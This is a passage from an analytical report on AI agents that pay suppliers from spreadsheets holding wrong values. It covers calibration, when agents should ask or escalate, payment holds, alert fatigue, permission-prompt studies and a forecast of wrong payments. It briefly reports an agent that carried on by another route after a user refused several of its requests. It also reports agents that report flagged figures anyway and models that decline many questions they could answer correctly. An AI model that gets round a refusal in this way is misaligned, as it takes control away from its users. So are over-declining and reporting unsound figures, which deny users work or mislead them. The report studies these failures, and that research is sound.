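In the main study, 12 graduate students and four people who worked in financial analytics each did one task with PISTA and another with an ordinary agent. The ordinary agent was the same system without these features, and it made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The tasks included looking up prices, calculating weighted revenue and removing duplicates, and each task had five requirements.

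| Average | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People understood PISTA's work better and could correct it with shorter instructions, and both differences were statistically significant. The evidence that they caught more errors is weaker. They found about one extra problem every three sessions, and their finished workbooks were hardly any better. Participants said that PISTA helped them notice things they would have missed, but this is their own impression rather than a measurement.

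Participants also said they trusted PISTA more, which could become a problem. One said that as a result they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. That was too much trust, because barely half of the requirements were met.

Sabouri and colleagues studied mistakes in the agent's work, not wrong values in the files it received. PISTA would help if the agent had mistaken a year's spending for the amount due, because the user could see which column it had read. For the misaligned workbook, PISTA would correctly show that the agent had read Birch Paper's amount from Birch Paper's row, but not that the amount in that row was wrong. PISTA also makes each change before the user inspects it, which is fine for a spreadsheet that keeps old versions but too late for a payment.

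### Holding payments and sampling them afterwards

Software can prepare some writes in full and hold them until they pass inspection. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that locks the relevant database tables, compares the proposed result with what the user authorised, and makes the change permanent only if the two agree. *Cordon* (2026) holds messages and other outside effects until they pass its checks. Neither system can reverse an outside action once it has happened.

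Holding a payment gives other checks time to work, but doesn't itself reveal an error. Suppose the agent prepares the payments on Monday and the firm releases them on Wednesday. If the clerk notices the misalignment and corrects the workbook on Tuesday, a freshness check at release will detect that the amounts have changed and stop the payments. If the clerk notices nothing, Birch Paper still gets the wrong $31,900, two days later. The hold also delays every correct payment by two days, which may mean a late fee or a lost discount.

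Sampling afterwards takes less work because the firm compares only some of its payments with the invoices, but it is a poor way to catch a rare mistake. If 2 of 200 payments are wrong and someone checks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong payment is 19%. If the same number go wrong every week, the chance rises to 88% over ten weekly checks. A firm can therefore use sampling to discover that its process is faulty, but it will already have made most of the wrong payments.

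Checking larger payments more often would make Birch Paper's overpayment easier to find and Cedar Tools' underpayment harder to find. The second effect may not matter much, because Cedar Tools has its own copy of the invoice and a good reason to complain about the missing $28,750. Birch Paper also has a copy of its invoice, but it has less reason to report an overpayment.

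## Whether an agent should voice doubt before it acts

Before paying, the agent could have asked the clerk whether the firm really owed Birch Paper $31,900. A clerk who then looked up the invoice would have found the shifted amounts within minutes. But an agent that asks about every amount saves hardly any work, so it has to choose which ones to ask about. The obvious way to choose is by its own confidence, which a language model can state as a percentage.

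### Sure of the sum, less sure of the inputs

Suppose an agent adds up several cells and is 99% sure that it chose the right cells and added them correctly. If there is a 95% chance that the values in those cells are right, the total has about a 94% chance of being right (0.99 × 0.95). An agent that reports 99% accounts for its own possible mistakes but omits the larger risk that the values are wrong.

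Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent whose two steps each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both steps succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the chance is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. With 99% and 95%, the assumption hardly matters, because the true figure must lie between 94% and 95%. The error grows in longer tasks. In one of their experiments, 62% of runs got through the first 20 steps without a setback, while multiplying the success rates of the separate steps gives 49%.

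An agent's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the agent is right, so that claims made with 90% confidence are true nine times in ten. Researchers measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group claims by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. Suppose an agent makes 800 payments at 99% confidence and 200 at 90%. If 97.5% of the 800 and 85% of the 200 are correct, the gaps are 1.5 and 5 percentage points, and the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.2 points.

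A low calibration error doesn't make confidence useful. If 1% of the amounts in a firm's workbooks are wrong, an agent that reports 99% confidence in every amount is perfectly calibrated, but it is as confident about Birch Paper's wrong amount as about Alder Freight's right one. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The agent that is 99% sure of everything would score 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

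### Why a silent error raises no doubt

A model can become less confident only if something in its input conflicts with the wrong value. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, using Qwen3-8B, a small model, in a simulated customer-service job for an online shop. When the agent looked up an order, they replaced one field's value with another valid one and measured whether this made the result harder to predict from the conversation so far.

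In 31 cases they changed the ID of a payment method after the true ID had already appeared in the conversation, and the false result was harder to predict in 30 of them. In six other cases the true ID had not yet appeared, and the false result was not harder to predict in any of them. The amount beside Birch Paper resembles those six cases because the agent had seen no other figure for that supplier.

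An agent may also register a conflict without changing what it does. In 16 of the cases with a false payment ID, the model was not already almost certain of its next step, so a surprise could have changed it. The false ID never changed the model's most likely action. When the lookup returned an error message instead, that action changed in 15 of 22 comparable cases.

Without a conflicting figure, the agent knows only the base rate of errors, such as 1% of values being wrong. That rate is the same for all four suppliers, so the agent can't use it to tell which amount to doubt.

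Looking something up can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model working from memory with versions that could use tools. It looked only at questions that every version got wrong, so high confidence was always a mistake. On two sets of factual questions, average confidence rose from 88% to 95% and from 86% to 97% when the model had been trained to search the web. On mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to between 87% and 89% when the model had been trained to run code. A program that crashes or returns an absurd number gives the model a reason to doubt its answer. Reading a workbook is closer to searching, where a document with a wrong answer looks much like one with a right answer.

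A model's calibration also depends on what its search returns. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration got worse when none of the retrieved passages was useful and became very good when a single useful passage was among ten. Xuan and colleagues rewarded a model during training when its confidence matched its accuracy, which reduced calibration error by up to 68%. Such training can teach a model how reliable its usual sources are, but not how often a clerk at a particular firm misaligns pasted data.

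Doubt can also be lost before it reaches the agent that acts. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one component turns partial or noisy search results into a neat summary, which the next component treats as solid evidence. Passing along a single confidence score would only partly fix this. A person or agent who receives a score of 70% can tell that the answer is risky, but not whether to check the supplier, the amount or the date.

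### Confidence during a long task

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. Two agents had at most six steps to answer each of 300 questions that required looking up several articles. Two others had at most 50 steps to attempt each household chore in a text-based simulation. The gaps below are the average stated chance of success minus the share of runs that succeeded, in percentage points.

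| Agent | Task | Runs that succeeded | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Chores | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chores | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in a task, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. Runs that are going well tend to finish early, so those still going near the limit are mostly failing, and the agents didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions, but its calibration error was twice as large, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

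In the household tasks, a rule based only on the step number predicted success better than the agents' stated confidence did. The rule scored 76% and 77% on the separation measure, compared with 53% for Qwen's confidence and 29% for Llama's. Llama's score was below 50% because it usually stated higher confidence in runs that failed. On the questions, stated confidence did somewhat better than the step number, though for Qwen2.5-32B the difference could be due to chance.

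Doubt would have been most valuable early, but the agents didn't have it then. At the step where a household run first went wrong, both models were about 85% confident in their action. They later undid the damage in about six in ten of these runs, but no more than one in ten went on to succeed, because the repairs had used up too many steps.

### When a question is worth its cost

A firm doesn't need perfect confidence to decide when its agent should ask. Let *q* be the chance that a value is wrong, *d* the chance that asking exposes the mistake, *L* the loss if the agent acts on a wrong value, and *c* the cost of asking, including the person's time and any delay. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *qL*. If it asks first, the firm pays *c* and still suffers the loss when the answer fails to expose the mistake, for an expected total of *c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L*. Asking is cheaper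 when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If a value has a 1% chance of being wrong, and asking a person about it costs $20 and has a 60% chance of exposing an error that is there, then asking breaks even when the error would cause a loss of $20 / (0.01 × 0.6), or about $3,333. The 60% is the average detection rate for people who look for errors in spreadsheets, but the right figure depends heavily on what the person answering can see. The detection rates of 5% and 95% below are guesses for two extreme cases.

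| Situation | Chance the value is wrong | Chance that asking exposes it | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person searches about as well as an average inspector | 1% | 60% | $3,333 |
| The person sees only the same workbook | 1% | 5% | $40,000 |
| The person has the invoice | 1% | 95% | $2,105 |
| The amount is ten times the supplier's usual one | 83% | 60% | $40 |

The 83% comes from the earlier example in which the agent could see a supplier's past payments. That one piece of outside evidence lowers the break-even loss from thousands of dollars to $40, a much larger drop than any improvement in the person's attention could produce.

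*L* is the expected loss, not the size of the payment. Birch Paper received $28,750 too much. If Birch is 95% likely to return the money, and getting it back takes $200 of staff time, the expected loss is about $1,640, which is too low to justify a question at the 1% base rate. If the firm can't recover the money, the loss is $28,750 and the agent should ask. The agent can't know the size of a mistake beforehand, so it has to estimate *L* from the size of the payment and how easily the firm could recover it.

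The formula leaves out the chance that the person who answers will replace a right amount with a wrong one. Suppose this happens to one correct amount in 200 and causes the same loss. In 10,000 questions, the person would then prevent 60 wrong payments and cause about 50, which raises the break-even loss from $3,333 to about $19,000.

The rule applies the *value of information*, an idea from decision theory that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Researchers have recently built it into agents. In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent estimates how much each question it could ask would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and picks the question with the highest score. If no question scores above zero, it acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds a check for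 whether the user can correct the action afterwards. If so, acting first becomes more attractive.

These agents mostly ask people what they want, and people usually know that. A clerk who pasted the wrong amount doesn't know it is wrong, so *d* is lower for bad data than for an unclear request.

The downside of asking also depends on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that searches for the missing information itself leaves the person free to help with other tasks, and an agent that asks can work on something else while it waits. A firm with 50 agents has to consider each question alongside the others its staff receive that day.

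### Do models ask at the right time?

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) study *escalation*, in which an agent hands a decision to a person instead of acting. They assume the person is always right (*d* is 100%), so the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%. They also prove that a steady bias in the agent's confidence raises the firm's costs, because it shifts the threshold by the same amount. If the right threshold is 99% and an agent overestimates its accuracy by two points, it will ask only when its true chance of being right is below 97%.

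Researchers tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. Each model received a case and a hint from a simple statistical rule, along with the rule's accuracy. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy of the hints to estimate the point at which each model escalated half the time.

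That threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so those two would escalate more than half of their decisions even if the hint were always right. Size and model family didn't predict the threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller relative of GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. A firm that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could see its agent go from escalating rarely to escalating often, even if its instructions stayed the same.

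The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also inaccurate when they received no hint. They were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Telling a model what mistakes cost can help, especially if it also reasons before deciding. These are the shares of correct choices between acting and escalating when a mistake cost four times as much as asking:

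| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62% | 65% |
| Hint and costs | 64% | 76% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint and calculate the expected cost. It made almost every choice correctly, even on a type of decision it hadn't seen in training. But when they removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the same calculation with it. Its arithmetic was still right, but at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. An agent with a workbook is in the same position unless the firm supplies an accuracy figure, because workbooks don't come with one.

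There is good evidence that models act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. In the first round, when it had to answer, it got 63.7% right. When it could decline and was prompted to be careful, it declined 56.6% of the time. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it would decline far better than question difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%.

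To test whether low confidence causes a model to decline questions, the researchers shifted the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, toward low or high confidence. The share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest. Declining when confidence is low therefore doesn't guard against silent errors in which a wrong value leaves the model's confidence high.

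GPT-4o also declined many questions it would have answered correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was 69.1%, only about five points higher than when it answered every question. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *I-CALM* when they simply told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain. GPT-5 mini then answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, while a Llama model answered almost none.

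Results improved when the instructions offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, asked for a confidence score, and included some principles about honesty. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the model is more than 70% confident. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, keeping 81% of its right answers and withholding 64% of its wrong ones. Withholding its least confident answers without this scoring worked slightly better for GPT-5 mini, but the scoring worked better on average across three models.

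Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. In "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These tests, like those of Kumaran and Zong, measure recall of facts. A model that declines to guess who won a prize in 2010 may still copy a wrong amount from a workbook, because the workbook gives it an answer.

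### Say so, keep quiet, or hold the payment

One view is that an agent should always show its doubt to the user. The user may have the invoice, remember a phone call with the supplier, or know that the workbook was a mess last week, but can't use any of this if the agent appears certain. Showing doubt also leaves the decision with the person who will be held responsible for it.

The opposing view is that written doubt is mostly uninformative. An agent that relies on a base rate would have to add the same warning to every payment, which wouldn't help anyone find the wrong amount. People would soon stop reading the warnings and might then miss one about a real problem. A firm could also use them to shift the blame to a clerk who had no realistic chance of catching the error.

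A third approach is for the agent to act on its doubt. It compares the amount with the invoice, or holds the payment until somebody has, instead of writing "this amount may be incorrect". Checking can produce new evidence, which a written warning can't. But this approach can also delay correct payments, and it depends on having something to check the amount against.

How people respond to warnings is an empirical question, and researchers have studied it in several settings.

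### What people do with stated doubt

The way an AI words its doubt can affect how carefully people treat its answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made users more likely to verify an answer. In a study by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while impersonal statements of uncertainty were less effective.

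Making people more careful doesn't always improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews a comparison in which hedged answers lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without improving accuracy. Apparently, people became more suspicious of both right and wrong answers. In another experiment it describes, showing the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases the AI found hard. A clerk who sees only the workbook also struggles with the cases the agent finds hard. The review also cites evidence that whether people accept an AI's answers depends more on their own experience of its accuracy than on its stated confidence. Users may therefore ignore doubts voiced by an agent that has paid correctly for a year.

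Some people barely react when an AI voices doubt. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants rated their confidence in decisions they had made with an AI's advice. Their confidence was only 0.2 to 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale when the AI reported low certainty.

Showing an AI's uncertainty in more detail can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no information about uncertainty, while others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

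Shading made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, apparently because the scores felt like a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though the questions may have been too hard for any display to help. These results are a reason to worry about putting a confidence score in every cell of the payment run's workbook.

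### What people do with requests for approval

People have to respond to requests for approval, but they grant most of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a more revealing experiment, researchers replaced one prompt in a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to these prompts, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the commands were much easier to recognize as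 wrong than Birch Paper's $31,900.

People also approved too much in smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done, depending on the permission system. Of 16 people surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the prompts go away.

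The content of an agent's request for approval seems to matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of the 105, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do, for example because it showed a command without the files it would change. By contrast, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents. Users are clearly reading these plans, though the 39% isn't a rate of error detection, because they may reject some plans for reasons of taste.

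### Thirty years of ignored alerts

Hospitals have had this problem for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn about an allergy, a dangerous combination or a high dose. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

Ignoring an alert was often the right decision. A doctor might already know, for instance, that the patient tolerated the drug. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Allergy alerts seem to have been especially unhelpful, since at least 63% of their overrides were appropriate in every study that assessed them. For alerts about patients with kidney problems, the share of appropriate overrides was as low as 27%. So a high override rate can mean that people are careless,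 that the alerts are poor, or both.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed more than a million reminders to 112 clinicians, about matters such as vaccines and cancer screening, to find out what makes people stop responding. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians didn't become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over time.

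These comparisons are between clinicians, so other differences in their work could explain part of the effect. But if the pattern holds for agents, a firm should worry more about how many warnings arrive together and how often they repeat than about how long they have been in use. Putting a warning about the same base rate beside every supplier, every Monday, would create both problems.

People do value informative alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described dismissing alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they had opened a patient's record for another purpose. One said doctors would appreciate a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

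### What should trigger a hold

The evidence on people favors asking rarely and about specific problems, but an agent needs a good way to tell when to ask, and so far its own doubt is a poor one. The table applies Kraishan's rates for plausible wrong values (58.8%) and false alarms (26.8%) to 10,000 payments, 100 of them wrong. It compares the result with an invoice check assumed to catch 95% of wrong amounts and stop 2% of correct ones.

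| What makes the agent ask | Questions | Questions about a wrong payment | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | $200,000 |
| The agent's own doubt | 2,712 | 59 (2%) | $54,240 |
| A mismatch with the invoice | 293 | 95 (32%) | $5,860 |

Someone checking the agent's own doubts would find nothing wrong 98% of the time and would have good reason to stop looking. Kraishan's tasks weren't payment runs, and newer models may raise fewer false alarms. But the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% (or 0.6% at the same 58.8%) before even half of the questions concerned a wrong payment. The invoice check's usefulness also depends on its false-alarm rate. If it stopped 14% of correct payments, about the rate at which Luxembourg's payee checks find no match, only 6% of the questions would concern a wrong amount.

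An agent can therefore hold a payment even when it has not flagged any doubt. The firm can set the trigger in advance, based on the size of the payment, the chance of getting the money back and the result of an automatic check. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests repeatedly, which the study suggests may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. It recommends showing whether an action is recoverable and saving stronger warnings for actions that aren't.

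When a held payment does reach a person, the agent can point out that the workbook has $31,900 for Birch Paper but the invoice has $3,150. The clerk can settle that conflict in seconds, whereas "I am 94% confident in this payment" doesn't show the clerk where to look.

Holds can also cause harm, as hospitals have found with *hard stops*, which block an order instead of only warning about it. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* reports that a hard stop reduced unnecessary tests for a gut infection, with no reported harm from delayed testing, and describes hard stops as more effective than warnings that doctors can dismiss. But *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a case in which an alert that was almost a hard stop caused clinically important delays to treatment. The same one-day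 hold can be sensible for invoices and harmful for payroll, because suppliers can usually wait a day for their money but employees may not be able to.

A hold also has to block the payment itself, not just one way of making it. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, then saw it continue by another approach.

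## How many wrong writes the spreadsheet evidence predicts

An agent makes a wrong write when a value it relies on is wrong, the error changes the result, the agent goes ahead anyway, and no later check stops it. Multiplying the chances of these events gives a rough forecast of the number of wrong writes, *W*:

*W* = *N* × [1 − (1 − *eh*)ᵐ] × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *k*)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *m* values behind a write contains an error that matters.

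| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of writes | 1,000 payments | Chosen for the example |
| *m* | Values each write relies on | 5 | Assumed |
| *e* | Chance that a value is wrong | 1% | Audits of spreadsheet formulas |
| *h* | Share of errors that change the result | 0.6 | Powell and colleagues |
| *a* | Share of harmful errors the agent catches and handles | 0.44 | Kraishan, corrected for false alarms |
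| *k* | Share of the rest that a later check stops | 0 or 0.6 | People searching spreadsheets for errors |

The five values might be the supplier's name, the bank account, the amount, the currency and the due date. Each has a 0.6% chance of containing a harmful error (0.01 × 0.6), so the chance that none of the five does is 0.994⁵, or about 97%. About 30 of the 1,000 payments start with a harmful error. The agent catches 44% of them, which leaves about 17 wrong payments. If a later check stops 60% of those, about 7 are sent.

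These are long-run averages. If errors were independent, a batch of 1,000 payments with no later check would usually contain 9 to 25 wrong ones. Because real errors cluster, most batches would contain fewer, but an occasional misaligned paste would produce hundreds.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values. Only the last row includes a later check.

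| Input | Low and high values | Wrong payments per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | 0.29% (typed once from a form) to 6.57% (found in medical records) | 5 to 102 |
| *m* | 1 to 19 | 3 to 61 |
| *h* | 0.22 to 0.87 | 6 to 24 |
| *a* | 0.59 to 0.10 | 12 to 27 |
| *k* | 0 to 0.98 | 17 to 0.4 |

The later check makes the largest difference, followed by the error rate and the number of values, and the agent's vigilance makes the smallest. Halving the number of wrong payments through vigilance alone would require *a* to rise from 44% to 72%. A later check that catches half of the remaining errors has the same effect, whichever model the firm uses.

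The range for *e* is wide mainly because it covers different kinds of data. If *e* is between 0.8% and 1.8%, the range Powell and colleagues found for formulas, the forecast runs only from 13 to 30 wrong writes. A firm could narrow the range much more by auditing a sample of its own payment lists than with a better model.

The high value for *h* comes from *RITE*, where a model classified 146 of 167 wrong values (87%) as errors that would change the business result. In a typical harmless case, the error made no difference because average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds both passed a 60-second threshold. The researchers chose values that seemed important and wrote questions that depended on them, so an error picked at random from a firm's files would matter less often.

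The high value for *k* comes from Dip and colleagues, who built a harness that tests each count an agent receives and withholds any that fails. Across seven models, it reduced wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7%, removing about 98% of them. On types of fault it wasn't designed for, the harness alone removed 60%. It prevents wrong answers mostly by leaving questions unanswered. When a quarter of the tasks contained a fault, the agents answered 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. A payment system that worked this way would delay payments to many suppliers.

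For the misaligned workbook, that harness would have a *k* of zero, while an invoice check would stop nearly all such errors. Because *k* depends on both the check and the kind of error, a firm can't apply one benchmark value to everything.

The payment run also needs different values for *m* and *h*. If the amount is the only doubtful value and any error in it changes the payment, *m* and *h* both equal 1. The forecast is then about 6 wrong payments per 1,000 at a 1% error rate, 2 at the rate for simple typing and 37 at the rate for medical records.

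### Numbers borrowed from other settings

Nobody has measured these inputs together, or on agents that pay suppliers. The 1% error rate is for formulas, but most values in a payment list are typed or pasted.

The 0.6 for *h* is measured per mistake, but *e* is measured per cell. One mistake can cover hundreds of cells, so the share of wrong cells that matter could be quite different. Powell and colleagues also traced each mistake to the dependent cell they judged most important. A mistake that changes that cell may not affect the figure an agent needs. So 0.6 is too high for a figure chosen at random, though it is too low for an amount the agent pays directly.

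Kraishan's agents often had information that contradicted the wrong value, such as a fuel level that exceeded the tank's capacity or a list that had lost an item since the agent last read it. An agent that sees an amount only once has no such information, so 44% is probably too high for the payment run.

The formula also assumes that the later check is as good at finding errors the agent missed as it is at finding errors in general. If both look at the same workbook, the errors left for the check will be mostly hard ones. If it finds only 38% of them, as the second inspector did in the earlier example of easy and hard errors, about 10 wrong payments would go out instead of 7.

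### Agents that notice and carry on

Kraishan's 44% measures how often agents notice an error, but *a* should count only the errors they also handle. Dip and colleagues found that when another model reviewed the results of consistency tests and flagged a count as suspect, agents still reported that count in 77.4% of cases. If a payment agent did the same with the errors it noticed, it would stop only about 10% of harmful errors (0.44 × 0.226), and the forecast would rise from 17 wrong payments to 27.

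The agents often noticed the problem. In a related test with plain warnings, their average stated confidence fell from 100% on fault-free runs to 43% after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They seem to have given a number because the question asked for one. When a short instruction allowed them to say that the count couldn't be determined, wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. That rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models, so a firm would have to test the instruction on its own agent.

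In Kraishan's trials, agents reached the fault-free result about equally often whether they noticed a fault (55.6%) or not (55.7%). These figures combine several kinds of fault, and wrong values were both the hardest to notice and among the easiest to recover from. Within each kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, but part of that gap came from differences between models. In *RITE*, 58% of the agents that noticed a wrong value never got a newer result from the tool that supplied it.

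So 27 may be a better forecast than 17 for an agent with no clear way to hold a payment. An agent whose instructions explicitly allow a hold could come closer to 17.

### Do agents resemble people who use spreadsheets?

The forecast assumes that agents resemble the people whose spreadsheets researchers have studied. This assumption holds best for wrong amounts already in the workbook, because *e* is the same for a clerk and an agent that read the same cells.

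Missing documentation also affects both people and agents, but probably hurts agents more. When Powell and colleagues showed developers their errors, many weren't surprised. Some already knew a formula "wasn't quite right", while others said the result was close enough or that nobody used it any more. The developers knew which numbers to ignore but hadn't written them down. An abandoned total does no harm until an agent finds and uses it, so the same error can have a higher *h* for an agent than for the person who made it.

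Agents and people both accept wrong values that look plausible. In *AgentCheck*, agents handled stale or otherwise faulty data correctly in about 4 to 5 of every 10 scenarios, compared with about 9 in 10 for tool errors. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the success rate after timeouts from 30% to 100%, but the rate for stale data stayed at 30% to 40%.

An agent could do better than a person by reading every cell, recalculating every total and fetching every value twice, all at little cost. Agents rarely do this unprompted. *RITE* tested ten models, and in only 147 runs, or roughly 9%, did they make another call to the tool that had returned the wrong value. They got the correct value in 87 of those runs, and in the other 60 they got something that was neither the correct value nor the planted one. Telling one model, GLM-5.2, to question every result more than tripled how often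 it made the extra call, so a firm can get at least some of this advantage by giving its agents such an instruction.

A clerk may sense that a figure looks odd, which is probably the biggest difference between people and agents, and it is also the hardest to measure. The 60% average comes from people whom researchers had asked to find errors. Nobody has measured how many errors clerks catch while paying bills, so the effect of replacing them with an agent that catches 44% is unknown. It would nearly triple the wrong payments if experienced clerks catch 80% of errors, but reduce them if clerks catch only 30%.

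Agents also work faster, so more wrong payments go out before somebody notices, even though the number per 1,000 stays the same. Suppose a firm discovers a problem after one day. At the starting rates with no later check, a worker who makes 50 payments a day would have made about one wrong payment by then, and an agent that makes 1,000 would have made 17.

### Ten agents with the same blind spot

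A firm might hope that a second agent will catch what the first one misses. This works poorly if both tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of a model were wrong on the same forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. With a correlation of *ρ*, a group of *n* agents is worth about

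*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, that is 10 / 7.1, or about 1.4.

If the same correlation applies to payment agents that each miss 56% of harmful errors, a second agent would miss 0.56 + 0.68 × 0.44, or about 86%, of the errors the first one missed. Adding it would reduce the 17 wrong payments only to about 14, whereas adding an independent second agent would reduce them to about 9.

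Buying the second agent from another company may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But forecasting probably exaggerates the problem. If three models independently give an event a 60% chance and it happens, they all have the same error, even if 60% was a reasonable forecast.

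The table-reading experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to a payment run. Repeated readings by one model tended to miss the same rows, but the experiment doesn't show how much a reading by a different model would help.

### What field data exists

No published field study seems to count wrong writes that agents made because of wrong data. The closest evidence comes from ordinary business payments and from models that advise people.

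Trustmi, which screens business payments, analysed $240 billion of them over one year. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that $1 in every $48, or 2.1%, involved an error that Trustmi stopped. About half of that was duplicate invoices and payments, which the formula leaves out. Data-entry mistakes and currency mismatches made up 20% each, so together they affected about 0.8% of the money. If errors were equally common in large and small payments, about 8 in every 1,000 payments would have one of these two errors.

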